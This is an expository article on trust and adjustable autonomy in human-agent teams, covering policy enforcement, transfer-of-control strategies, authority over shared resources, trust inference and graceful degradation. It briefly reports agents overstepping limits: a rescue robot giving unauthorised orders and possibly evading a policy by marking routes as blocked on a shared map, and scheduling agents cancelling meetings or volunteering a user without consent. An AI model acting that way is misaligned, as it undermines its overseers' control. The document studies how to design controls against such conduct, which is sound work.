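People in the middle of a task usually know whether someone can take over from the agent, but not whether their distrust of it is warranted. If someone can take over, this uncertainty does little harm, because moderately reducing the agent's autonomy is reasonable either way. If nobody can, warranted and unwarranted distrust call for opposite responses, and the choice may depend entirely on what the team knows about the agent. A team that will have nobody to take over therefore needs evidence of the agent's reliability before the work begins.

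### Violations of integrity

The database agent's errors were failures of competence, but the rescue robot's violation was one of integrity. Research on human organizations suggests that controls are a less complete answer to integrity violations. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) argue that formal rules and contracts often fail to restore trust because they address concerns about reliability at a particular task but not concerns about whether the other party shares one's values, which they call value congruence. They support the theory with a case study of how organizations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS.

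*Why Institutional Trust Breaks Down and How to Rebuild It*, a later account of Sitkin's research from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, makes a similar distinction. People can often forgive an institution's lapses in reliability, but when the lapses look systemic, they start to ask whether they can trust the institution at all.

Both sources are about people and institutions, and Sitkin and Roth ask whether controls restore trust. A team that only wants to need less trust can accept controls that don't restore it. The distinction still matters to that team because narrower permissions do not change the priorities that led to the violation. The robot can no longer give orders, but it still plans, and the rescuer may still follow its advice. If the robot gives its search plan too much weight, it may recommend the same side corridor and leave out the reasons against it.

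This undermines approval in particular. A reviewer who relies on the agent's description of a change may pass a risky deletion that the agent labeled a routine cleanup. The company might have estimated L from how often its reviewers catch honest mistakes, but they will catch a smaller share of misleading proposals. When p is 0.80, approval becomes worse than manual work if the share they catch falls below four in five.

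After a violation of integrity, reviewers need information that the agent does not control, such as the exact command and a test run on a copy of the data. If they have none, the team should assess advice as a separate task, conclude that the agent does not meet the requirement for it, and stop asking for its advice. The agent can still do work that people can check directly, such as a rescue robot lifting a beam while a rescuer watches.

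A team can have good reason to keep using an agent whose priorities differ from its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people routinely delegate to others with different values because their greater competence makes up for the difference. In its model, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating a limited range of tasks may not. The model assumes that both parties reason perfectly about probabilities and always maximize expected value. Real people and agents do neither, so the result supports delegating a limited range of tasks but doesn't establish what the limit should be.

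Some rules can also help even if they reassure no one. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes between the controlling and coordinating sides of contracts. In the rescue, forbidding the first robot to give orders is a form of control. The team also coordinates by agreeing that the rescuer will direct the second robot while the first searches the north side, and the rescuer needs that agreement even if the first robot's values remain in doubt.

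### Moral decisions and split-second tasks

Sometimes an agent's autonomy should be reduced even when trust in it is high. Webb and Hunt describe a robot that must choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian evacuate. They say the robot should ideally pass the choice to a human teammate. In their view, people are responsible for aligning the robot's actions with human values, and the level of trust needed for a robot to settle such a dilemma alone is too high to meet.

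The formula fits this case badly. Setting L so high that no realistic p is enough would misrepresent why the robot should not decide. Webb and Hunt's point is partly about who has the right to decide, and a robot does not gain that right by being correct more often. It is clearer to treat the decision as outside the robot's permitted set than as a case of insufficient trust.

The robot might make a better choice than a person who is exhausted or has a poor view of the scene. Someone who cares only about the outcome would let the robot decide in those cases, while someone who thinks a person must be answerable for such choices would accept some worse outcomes to keep the decision with a person. Measuring the robot's accuracy more precisely will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about responsibility.

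Another difficulty is that sometimes no human can act in time. If a child steps in front of a self-driving car and the car waits for a human to approve braking, it will hit the child before the answer comes. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this strong dependence, and in such cases premise 4 fails.

People can still take over slower decisions. They can lower the car's maximum speed, keep it away from schools or send it out only in daylight. These limits reduce the number of split-second decisions the car has to make and the damage a wrong one would do. If they don't reduce the risk enough, the team should stop using the agent for the task.

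### Coactive design as an alternative

So far, the argument has assumed that the way to need less trust is to take decisions away from the agent. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues think this focus on dividing up control neglects how much people and agents depend on each other during the work. They advocate coactive design, in which engineers start from these dependencies and build the agent to support them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, identify three properties that a team needs:

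- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and the team, visible to the other.
- Predictability: each party acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

In the rescue, this would leave the robot's level of autonomy unchanged. The rescuer could see and change the robot's search plan and the messages it intends to send.

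An experiment by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, shows what can go wrong without these properties. Twenty-four students each played a computer game in which they and a software agent had to find colored blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes, and it reported only when it had finished an assigned task.

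Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each movement. At the second, one command covered several movements, such as going to a room and entering it. At the third, the student told the agent to find or deliver a block of a given color, and the agent chose where to look. At the highest, the agent did everything after a single command, including choosing whether to look for a block or deliver one.

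As autonomy rose, students found the agent less demanding to manage but harder to follow and anticipate. At the highest level, the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level, and the two players spent time holding blocks of the same color. Five of the ten blocks that went missing during the experiment did so at that level. 63% of students said the team performed best at the third level, and 17% said the highest. Students also preferred to play again at the third level, which one described as "automatic, but still have control."

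The effect on performance is less clear. Average completion times did not differ significantly between autonomy levels. Johnson and colleagues note that 83% of students were not fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would produce about 75%. The evidence that too much autonomy harmed the team comes instead from the coordination failures and the students' preferences.

Since the agent made no mistakes, the trouble at the highest level came from students not knowing what it was doing. This supports coactive design's diagnosis but does not show that its remedy is better than reducing autonomy. The researchers deliberately left out any display of the agent's plan, so they could not test whether one would have solved the problem. Lowering autonomy from the highest level to the third, where students again chose what the agent should do next, did reduce the blocking.

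The 2014 paper offers some evidence about reducing autonomy. Johnson and colleagues' team entered a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back, but the robot could not check its own grip, and the script failed repeatedly. The team then had the script run one step at a time and showed the operator each step in advance. This was still inadequate because the operator had to abandon the script and make a new one after any failure. The arrangement worked once the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps.

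Over five hose runs in the contest, the operator used about 50 scripts and let half of them run without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The teams differed in too many ways to attribute the win to coactive design, but the history of the script shows that seeing the robot's next step did not help enough until the operator could also change it.

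The final version gave the operator more control over the grasp than the original script had. In this case, coactive design partly reduced the agent's autonomy, and it did so well because the operator stepped in only where it was useful. The trust formula suggests why this works. A person who can see and redirect an agent catches more of its mistakes, which lowers L, and doesn't have to approve every step, which keeps G high.

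Observability has the same weakness as approval when an agent has violated someone's trust. A display helps only if it shows what the agent is going to do, so it should draw on the robot's actual commands, not the robot's description of them. Engineers also have to build such displays before the mission.

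## How control is shifted between agent and human

Engineers have built several kinds of mechanisms for reducing an agent's autonomy while work continues. Some block the agent's actions, some pass single decisions to a person for a limited time, some divide rights over equipment, and some mix the person's commands with the agent's. They differ in how much they depend on the agent's cooperation, which matters if the agent has already ignored one limit. They also need a trigger, and if that trigger is lost trust, the system has to infer it because nobody can observe trust directly.

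### Changing permissions from outside the agent

KAoS, developed at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, is software that uses policies to govern software agents and robots. A policy is a rule that permits, forbids or requires a type of action under certain conditions. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* that policies can regulate the parts of a system without changing their code or requiring their cooperation.

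The enforcement software has to sit between the agent and whatever the agent acts through, such as a radio or a motor. It receives the requested action, the agent's identity and the circumstances, looks up the policies that apply, and either passes the request on or blocks it.

In the rescue mission, the policy might forbid the first robot from sending movement orders to the second without the rescuer's approval. The enforcement software checks each order the first robot's planner produces and discards any that the rescuer has not approved. This works whether the orders come from a programming error or from malicious code, because the agent can act only through a channel that other software controls.

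The protection extends only to the channels and actions that the policy covers. For example, if the first robot may not send orders but may still share its map, it can steer the second robot down the side corridor by marking every other route as blocked. Obligations are also harder to enforce than prohibitions. Software can block a forbidden message, but it cannot make an agent write a required report. At most, it can perform some duties itself, such as copying every message to the rescuer, or withdraw a permission when a report is missing.

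*Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) criticizes a similar approach in which the operator writes rules for the agent, such as one to consult the operator about where to land in a medical emergency. It objects that the operator has to supply a great many rules, that the rules may conflict, and that the agent cannot adapt by itself. For example, a rescue robot might have one rule to report every survivor immediately and another never to transmit near a gas leak. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority when the robot finds a survivor beside a leak.

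*Kaa* (2005) introduces Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), an extension of KAoS that addresses the problem of adaptation. The paper treats autonomy as having several dimensions and gives examples of how adjusting them might improve a team's performance. A team could change an agent's permissions and obligations, or extend its capabilities by giving it access to another sensor.

The person or system making the adjustment has to compare the options in the current situation. Suppose the first robot will propose ten more orders, and the rescuer needs half a minute to check each one. Requiring approval would then take five of the remaining twenty minutes. If forbidding the orders would force the rescuer to direct the second robot by hand for eight minutes, requiring approval takes less time. With thirty orders to check, however, approval would take fifteen minutes, so forbidding the orders would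 be faster.

### Passing one decision back and forth

Permissions work well for limits that stay in place for a while, but many decisions come up only once and have a deadline, and the person who should make them may be slow to answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied such decisions at the University of Southern California, where each user had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday, but the other participants might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for an answer.

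The first version learned from each user's past choices what to do and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely, so the researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. This led to several failures:

- One Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
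- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The researchers concluded that handing over control once and then either waiting or timing out was too rigid. They replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. H stands for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for changing the team's arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides. HDHA means it asks, postpones the meeting, asks again and finally decides.

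To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each one. Let Q<sub>H</sub> and Q<sub>A</sub> be the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, P(t) the probability density of the human answering at time t, and W(t) the cost to the team of having no decision until then. If both qualities stay constant, the expected utility of asking and then taking the decision back at time T is

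EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q<sub>H</sub> − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q<sub>A</sub> − W(T)].

The first part covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second part covers the rest.

Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.1t² from either value, so each minute subtracts more than the one before. Until the human answers, the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same, however long the agent has waited. In the researchers' experience, users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device.

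| Strategy | Value if the average reply takes 5 minutes | Value if the average reply takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent asks and waits indefinitely | 5.0 | −710 |
| Agent asks, then decides after 5 minutes | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Agent asks, then decides at the best moment | 6.5 (after 6 minutes) | 4.0 (after 30 seconds) |

The best time to stop waiting for an answer is when another minute would lose more than it is likely to gain. The expected gain is the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by the difference in quality. For a user at a desk, this is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 per minute, and after six minutes the loss from waiting grows faster than that. A fixed limit of five minutes is therefore nearly ideal for a user at a desk, but for a user who is away it is worse than not asking at all.

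Postponing the meeting temporarily stops the penalty for waiting from rising. If Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes at minute six, nobody is kept waiting for the next nine minutes. The chance of an answer in that time is about 83%, so the postponement is worth about 0.83 × 6, or 5.0. Postponing is better than deciding alone if the penalty for inconveniencing the other participants is less than 5.0. Each further delay annoys people more, so the researchers gave each repeated delay a larger penalty and ruled out a fourth.

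Scerri and colleagues built these costs into a Markov decision process, a planning method that calculates the best next step for every situation the agent might reach. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. The researchers report that the agents never repeated the earlier failures.

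This is encouraging, but the ten or so users belonged to the research group, and the researchers did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

When the researchers raised the planner's penalty for rescheduling, the agent, Friday, at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. With a small penalty, Friday could safely reschedule alone, and with a very large one, it could confidently rule rescheduling out. Raising the penalty for waiting had a similar effect, because waiting for an answer eventually became worse than acting alone, even when Friday's own decision was likely to be poor. Adding a large penalty to make an agent more cautious may therefore make it ask less.

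Lost trust also changes the formula's result, because it lowers people's estimate of the quality of the agent's decisions. If that estimate falls from 4 to 1, the difference in quality grows from 6 to 9, and the agent should wait nine minutes for the user at a desk instead of six. But an agent that estimates the quality of its own decisions will keep using 4, so somebody else should set that number when the agent's judgment is in doubt.

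Friday's users could also override the calculation with constraints, for example by forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. These constraints resemble KAoS policies, except that the agent's own planner applies them, so they are less useful when the planner is the source of the problem.

### Dividing authority over shared resources

A person and a robot sometimes try to control the same thing at the same time. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, developed a way to detect and resolve such conflicts at ONERA, the French aerospace research center, and the aerospace school ISAE. They divide authority by resource. A resource can be physical, such as steering or battery power, but it can also be a task, a piece of information or a constraint such as a safe distance from obstacles. For each resource, a party can have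 up to three rights over the other party, each stronger than the last:

- Access is the right to include the resource in its plans and use it.
- Preemption is the right to take the resource from the other party whenever it needs to.
- A control guarantee is the assurance that the other party cannot take the resource away.

When one party gains control, the other loses some. For example, if the human has a guarantee on the steering, the robot cannot have preemption over it.

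| Robot's right to steer | Human's right to steer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preemption | Only the human can steer |
| Access | Preemption | The robot steers until the human takes over |
| Access | Access | Each waits for the other to let go |
| Preemption | Preemption | Each can take the steering from the other indefinitely |

Teams can use these rights to reduce an agent's autonomy in one narrow area. If a robot has been seizing the steering from its operator, the team can reduce its steering right from preemption to access and leave its camera rights unchanged.

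The software detects conflicts by representing the plan as a graph of what each activity needs. For example, to reach a waypoint, the robot has to navigate, which requires steering, power, a known position and a safe distance from obstacles. A preemption conflict occurs when two parties use a resource they cannot share. A destruction conflict occurs when a resource in use disappears, for example because a sensor breaks. The software first looks for a new plan that doesn't change anyone's rights. If there is none, it changes the rights, and if that also fails, it gives up one or more goals.

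Suppose the robot is driving to a waypoint when the operator takes the joystick. Both are now using the steering, but the operator has preemption and the robot has only access, so the operator controls it and the robot looks for a plan that reaches both destinations. If the operator then drives too close to an obstacle, the software temporarily gives the robot preemption, and the robot steers away.

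That last step is risky when people have good reason to distrust the robot. If its distance sensor is faulty, the robot could take the steering away from an operator who can see that the path is clear. The team could prevent this by giving the operator a control guarantee, but then the robot couldn't correct the operator's mistakes. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the sensor or the operator is more likely to be wrong.

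Changing the rights in software is also not enough if the person does not notice the change. In an experiment with 14 people, each was steering a robot by hand to identify a target when the robot signaled a failing battery and started to return to base. Three indicators on the screen showed the change. Ten people did not understand the conflict and kept trying to identify the target, in most cases for the full 50 seconds. Eye tracking showed that the four who understood had all looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two indicators.

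In a second experiment, 12 people faced the same situation, but the software replaced the camera view for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Ten gave up control at once. The other two said they had noticed the conflict but thought there was still time before the battery ran out. The groups were small and the researchers ran the experiments separately, but the difference is large. The experiments do not show whether hiding the camera view without showing a message would have been enough.

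Knowing who caused a conflict can help the team choose a response. Mercier and colleagues' 2008 design labels each resource with its source and sorts conflicts by who disrupted the plan and whose plan it was. A similar label on the robots' messages might have helped the participants in the gas-leak exercise tell a failed radio link from an unhelpful robot.

### Blending two commands

In the methods described so far, one party at a time has control of a decision or a resource. With input blending, both have some control at every moment. The robot carries out a weighted average of their commands:

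command = a × agent's input + (1 − a) × human's input,

where a is between 0 and 1. If the agent asks for a speed of 1.0 meters per second and the human asks for 0.4, the robot drives at 0.88 when a is 0.8 and at 0.52 when a is 0.2. Lowering a moves the result smoothly towards what the human wants, which makes blending look like an ideal way to reduce autonomy by degrees.

Averaging the agent's and the human's commands works for speed because any speed between two safe speeds is usually safe. It can fail when steering around an obstacle. Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead, and the robot will hit it unless it turns at least 20° to one side. If the agent steers 30° to the right and the human steers 30° to the left, either command would avoid the pillar, but most weighted averages of the two would hit it.

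| Agent's weight (a) | Resulting direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24° right | The robot passes the pillar |
| 0.7 | 12° right | The robot hits the pillar |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | The robot hits the pillar |
| 0.3 | 12° left | The robot hits the pillar |
| 0.1 | 24° left | The robot passes the pillar |

A controller that gradually lowers a, the agent's share of control, from 0.9 to 0.1 as trust falls would pass through values at which the robot crashes, even though it is safe at both ends. The set of safe commands is not convex, meaning that a point between two safe commands can be unsafe. To avoid this, the person and the robot can agree on which side to pass before the software blends their steering, or the software can give one of them full control until the robot is past the pillar.

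The value of a also determines whether the person can overrule the agent. If the agent steers 30° to the right and the person wants to go straight, the person has to steer 7.5° to the left when a is 0.2, but 30° when a is 0.5. When a is 0.8, they would have to steer 120° to the left, which is impossible if the controls stop at 45°. If the agent can also steer up to 45°, the person can cancel every command only when a is 0.5 or less. If people distrust an agent, reducing a from 0.9 to 0.7 may therefore change how the robot feels to drive without ensuring that they can overrule the agent.

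The robots that Li and Zhang tested in a simulated earthquake rescue either follow an order or keep to their own plan, so they avoid the danger of averaging the two. At an autonomy level of 0.5, such a robot would pass the pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and never drive into it. But the person cannot predict which it will do. Someone who has lost trust in a robot because it ignored an order is unlikely to be reassured if it still ignores half of them.

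### Inferring trust from behavior

All of these mechanisms can respond to trust if the system can estimate it. Asking people would be simplest, but Webb and Hunt leave pop-up surveys out of their framework because surveys would be unwelcome during a dangerous mission. They suggest watching for behavior that tends to accompany falling trust, though each sign also has more innocent explanations.

| Possible sign of lost trust | Another explanation |
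|---|---|
| The person overrides the robot more often | The task has become harder, or the person knows something the robot does not |
| The person monitors the robot more closely | The robot is new to them, or they have little else to do |
| The person delegates fewer tasks | The remaining tasks suit a human better |
| The person keeps farther away from the robot | They are working in different parts of the building |

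Webb and Hunt propose combining several weak signs of trust in a Bayesian belief network, which represents trust as a hidden variable and updates its probability as evidence comes in. Each robot would keep one network for how much others trust it and another for how much it trusts them. Webb and Hunt have outlined this system but not tested it.

One sign they suggest is movement synchrony, meaning how closely a person and a nearby robot match each other's changes in speed. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) analyzes synchrony in the gas-leak exercise, which had 22 participants. Ultrasound beacons tracked each participant and both robots. Half of the participants lost contact with the robots from the third minute to the sixth. The researchers measured how synchrony changed from before the interruption to after it, using only periods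 when a robot was within two meters. They compared this with the change in trust on questionnaires given before and after the exercise.

Among people who had lost contact, those whose synchrony with the blue robot fell more also tended to lose more trust (a correlation of −0.65 between the increase in irregularity and the change in trust, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot, which most participants had worked with less, was weaker (−0.42) and not significant. Among people who kept contact throughout, the correlation was not significant for either robot.

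This is too little evidence to base a trigger on. The tracking system lost two participants' data, which left ten people in each group. With four correlations, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is nearly one in five. Webb and colleagues also point out that people may find it hard to get back into a rhythm with a robot after a three-minute break, whatever they think of the robot. The questionnaire measured trust in the robots overall, so it cannot show whether synchrony tracks trust in a particular robot.

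The same experiment shows how counting calls for help, a more obvious measure, could mislead. Participants who lost contact sent about 18 messages to the blue robot and 17 to the red one, compared with about seven and five in the other group. A system that treated these calls as a sign of delegation would rate these participants as more trusting, but they ended the exercise with less trust in the robots than the other group (61% compared with 81%). They probably called so often because nobody was answering.

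Li and Zhang infer trust from the timing of commands, which suits operators who are far from their robots. In their model, how often each possible message is likely to occur depends on earlier messages, whether the sender is human, and the person's trust in the robot. During practice, each student worked with one highly autonomous robot and one that nearly always obeyed, and then rated their trust in both. The researchers used this practice data to estimate how trust affected each student's messages. During the mission, the software estimated the level of trust that best explained new messages.

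Suppose a student asks a robot what it is doing once every four minutes on average when trust is high, and once a minute when trust is low. The software starts with an 80% probability that trust is high. If the student then asks three times in three minutes, which is nearly seven times as likely under low trust, that probability falls to about 37%. But the student may be asking because smoke has just blocked their view. Unless the model includes smoke, the software will treat this need for information as a loss of trust.

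The students did better with these robots, but the robots also explained their decisions and adjusted their autonomy, so the results do not show that the trust estimates were accurate. Nor did the researchers report checking the estimates against ratings during the mission. For dangerous work, Li and Zhang suggest acting on a pessimistic reading of the estimate instead of its average.

### Robots that act on inferred trust

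Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built and tested a complete controller of this kind. A simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask the person to steer its arm. If it tried by itself, the person could interrupt and take over. The robot succeeded with 97% of the objects that were easy to reach and 75% of those behind obstacles. The team gained three points if the robot succeeded alone, one if it asked for help, and none if the person interrupted. The team lost four points if the robot failed.

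The researchers first collected data from 33 people, who each completed 71 trials. They then estimated how each event changes trust, using the same kind of two-state model as in the hospital delivery experiment.

| Event | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 1.00 | 0 |
| Failure with an easy object | 0.29 | 0 |
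| Request for help with an easy object | 1.00 | 0 |
| Success with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Failure with a hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Request for help with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.13 |

People nearly always let the robot try easy objects, whether their trust in it was high or low. They let it try hard objects 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when trust was low. Under the best policy calculated from these figures, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

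This threshold comes mostly from the points. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points on average. Because the person may interrupt, the average falls to 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking for help is always worth one point. If only the next object mattered, the robot should therefore try alone when the probability of high trust is above 0.73. This is the same threshold to two decimal places, so accounting for future trust hardly changes what the robot should do.

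Eighteen other people then worked with the robot in two blocks of 40 trials. In one block it used this policy, and in the other it never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the policy and 69 without it, and people rated their trust in the robot higher after the block with the policy. The experiment supports giving up control over hard objects when trust seems low. But it does not show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust, because the researchers did not test a robot that asked for help with every hard object.

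A robot can also respond to lost trust by behaving more conservatively. In 2016, Xu and Dudek described robots that do this when they infer that a person has lost trust in them. A search robot might drive more slowly and keep farther from walls while still choosing its own route. This leaves the person with less to do than if they took over the steering. It would help if the person was worried about collisions, but it would not stop a robot from giving orders without permission.

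### Wrong estimates and wrong shifts

In the grocery experiment, if the robot treats low trust as high, it tries hard objects alone and loses about 0.46 points each time compared with asking for help. If it treats high trust as low, it asks unnecessarily and loses about 0.18 points. Overestimating trust therefore loses more than twice as many points here as underestimating it. The balance would be different in a task where the person was too busy to help.

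The estimates are also least reliable for people whose trust is low. The estimated probability that a request for help restores low trust is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. No participant rated their trust at 0, 1 or 2 on the scale of 0 to 10, so the model contains little information about people who have lost trust almost completely.

This uncertainty can lead the robot to take back control too early. The model starts with an estimated probability of 0.82 that trust is high. After one failure with a hard object, the estimate falls to 0.57, and the robot starts asking for help with hard objects. Each request then raises the estimate slightly because, in the model, asking repairs trust. After four requests, the estimate reaches 0.75 and the robot tries a hard object alone again, even if the requests had no effect on the person's trust.

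False alarms cause the opposite mistake, reducing the robot's autonomy when the person still trusts it. Suppose a person's trust falls below the trust requirement in 5% of the minutes of a mission, and a detector recognizes 80% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It will raise a correct alarm in 4% of all minutes and a false one in 9.5%, so about seven alarms in ten will be false. A system that cut the robot's autonomy at every alarm would usually give extra work to someone who still trusted the robot. Waiting for several signs over a few minutes would reduce the false alarms but leave a distrusted robot in control for longer.

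Reducing autonomy also changes the behavior from which the system infers trust. If a robot starts asking for approval before every action, the person has no reason to override it, so overrides fall to zero. A controller that treats few overrides as a sign of trust will then restore the robot's autonomy. The person starts overriding it again, the controller cuts its autonomy again, and the cycle repeats even though the person's trust has stayed low. To avoid this, the controller needs a measure of trust that suits the robot's current level of autonomy, such as how many of the robot's proposals the person rejects.

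## Graceful degradation and the human who takes over

Whatever the reason for cutting an agent's autonomy, the agent has to operate at a lower level of autonomy, and a person has to do the work it gives up. Engineers dealt with a version of this problem before anyone studied trust in robots, because machines break. In fault-tolerant engineering, graceful degradation means that a system keeps working with reduced function after losing a part, instead of failing completely. A driverless car that loses a distance sensor, for example, might slow down and stay in its lane until it reaches a place to park.

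Graceful degradation of autonomy means reducing it in steps, keeping the work safe and preserving as much useful function as possible at each one. The steps may look the same as after a fault, but an agent that has lost people's trust still has all its abilities. A distrusted rescue robot can still map corridors, listen for voices or suggest where to look next while the rescuer makes the decisions. Planning for lost trust means working out which of the robot's abilities are still useful to people who doubt its judgment, whereas planning for a fault means working out what the system can do without the missing part.

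An emergency stop is not graceful in this sense, because the robot loses all its useful function at once. An abrupt handover keeps the task going, but it isn't graceful either, because it gives the whole task without warning to a person who may not have been following. Either can still be the best choice at a given moment, for example when a van is about to hit a child.

In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial control, Bainbridge (1983) objected to any graceful degradation in machines and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. This is a good argument against hidden degradation, but a robot can lose autonomy in small steps and still announce each one clearly.

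### A ladder for one robot

The rescue robot could go down six steps. The first three match levels 5, 4 and 3 on the autonomy scale given earlier.

| Step | What the robot still does | What the rescuer must now do |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and reports | Chooses rooms and searches them at full speed | Read the reports and correct mistakes afterwards |
| Acts unless the rescuer objects | The same, with a short delay before each action | Watch for announcements and object in time |
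| Acts after approval | Plans and searches, but waits before each action | Judge and answer every proposal |
| Advises only | Maps, looks for survivors, suggests destinations, and drives where the rescuer sends it | Choose every destination |
| Moves under manual control | Provides a camera picture, motors and a radio | Steer every movement and interpret the picture |
| Stops safely | At most, relays radio messages and watches one spot | Search without it and recover it later |

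The change from objecting to approving matters more than its place in the table suggests, because it determines what happens when the rescuer is looking elsewhere. A robot that needs approval will wait, while one that acts unless someone objects will go ahead. Suppose the second robot announces each order ten seconds before sending it, and the rescuer glances at the screen once every thirty seconds. The rescuer will see only about a third of the orders in time to stop them, and the robot will have as much autonomy as before over the rest.

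Some robots should skip steps. A rescuer who has stopped asking for the robot's advice might keep using only its raw camera picture and its map. Manual control needs a working radio link, which may be unavailable in a damaged building. Where the robot stops also matters, since a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the other robot.

The ladder also looks different when we count what the whole team can do. Manual control preserves more of the first robot's function than a stop does, but it may preserve no more of the team's. If the rescuer has to steer the first robot by hand, the second one, which moves only on command, will probably stand still, leaving the team with one working searcher instead of two. Stopping the first robot and directing the second would also leave one searcher, and would take the rescuer less effort.

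### A delivery van with a remote operator

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built a working ladder for a driverless parcel van. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four modes:

- Full autonomous driving, in which the van drives by itself.
- Limited autonomous driving, in which the van drives while a remote operator watches continuously and shares responsibility for safety.
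- Remote manual driving, in which the operator drives.
- Emergency stop.

The van's monitoring software, which the researchers call a dependability cage, runs two checks. The first uses speed and steering angle to calculate a zone ahead that must stay clear, and registers an obstacle if more than a set number of laser scanner reflections fall inside it. The second measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. If either check fails, the software stops the van and alerts the operator, who can see live pictures and sensor data.

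The operator's response depends on the cause. If a garbage can narrows the road, the operator switches the van to limited autonomy, which reduces the clearance the van must keep. The van drives through and sends a request to return to full autonomy, and the operator checks that the road is clear before agreeing. If a person playing with a ball blocks the lane, the operator waits until the person has left and then restores full autonomy directly. If leaves cover the camera, the operator cannot remove them remotely and asks the postal worker on the route to wipe the lens.

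Limited autonomy is a slightly misleading name for the middle mode, because it allows the van to pass closer to obstacles than it may when driving alone. The operator's attention replaces some of the distance that had kept the van safe. If that attention lapses, the van is less safe than it was under full autonomy.

The van also drops straight to the bottom of the ladder and then climbs back to the middle. It therefore responds to each problem with an emergency stop first, even if it could have slowed down and steered around the obstacle. The researchers hope that a later version will switch directly from full to limited autonomy.

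They tested the system with a one-eighth-scale model car on an indoor track and with a full-size electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick. There, they drove the vehicle at a fixed object at between 5 and 20 meters per second. After they had adjusted the settings, the system detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Taken literally, this would be too late, because even with hard braking, at 8 meters per second squared, the vehicle needs about 1.6 meters to stop from the lowest speed and 25 meters from the highest. They may mean that the vehicle stopped a meter short of the object, but they give no stopping distances. In another test, they put a translucent bag over the camera, and the system detected this and requested a stop.

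The researchers call their evaluation qualitative and do not report how many runs they made, how often the monitor raised false alarms or how long operators took to respond. The tests show that control can pass from van to operator and back, but not how reliably it does so.

The team wrote the switching rules so that they could be checked by model checking, in which a program searches every state the rules can produce for one that breaks a safety requirement. According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, model checking can guarantee that the van stays in a safe state throughout a transfer, as long as the delays between the sensors, the van and the control center are negligible. The guarantee doesn't cover the time the operator needs to understand the picture.

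The monitor detects obstacles and blurred images, not lost trust, but the same modes could also be used when an operator loses trust in a van. An operator who had seen a van misjudge its clearance several times could keep it in limited autonomy for the rest of the day. This would work for one van, but the control center is supposed to supervise a whole fleet, and an operator who distrusted ten vans could not watch all ten continuously.

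### Staying safe when nobody takes over

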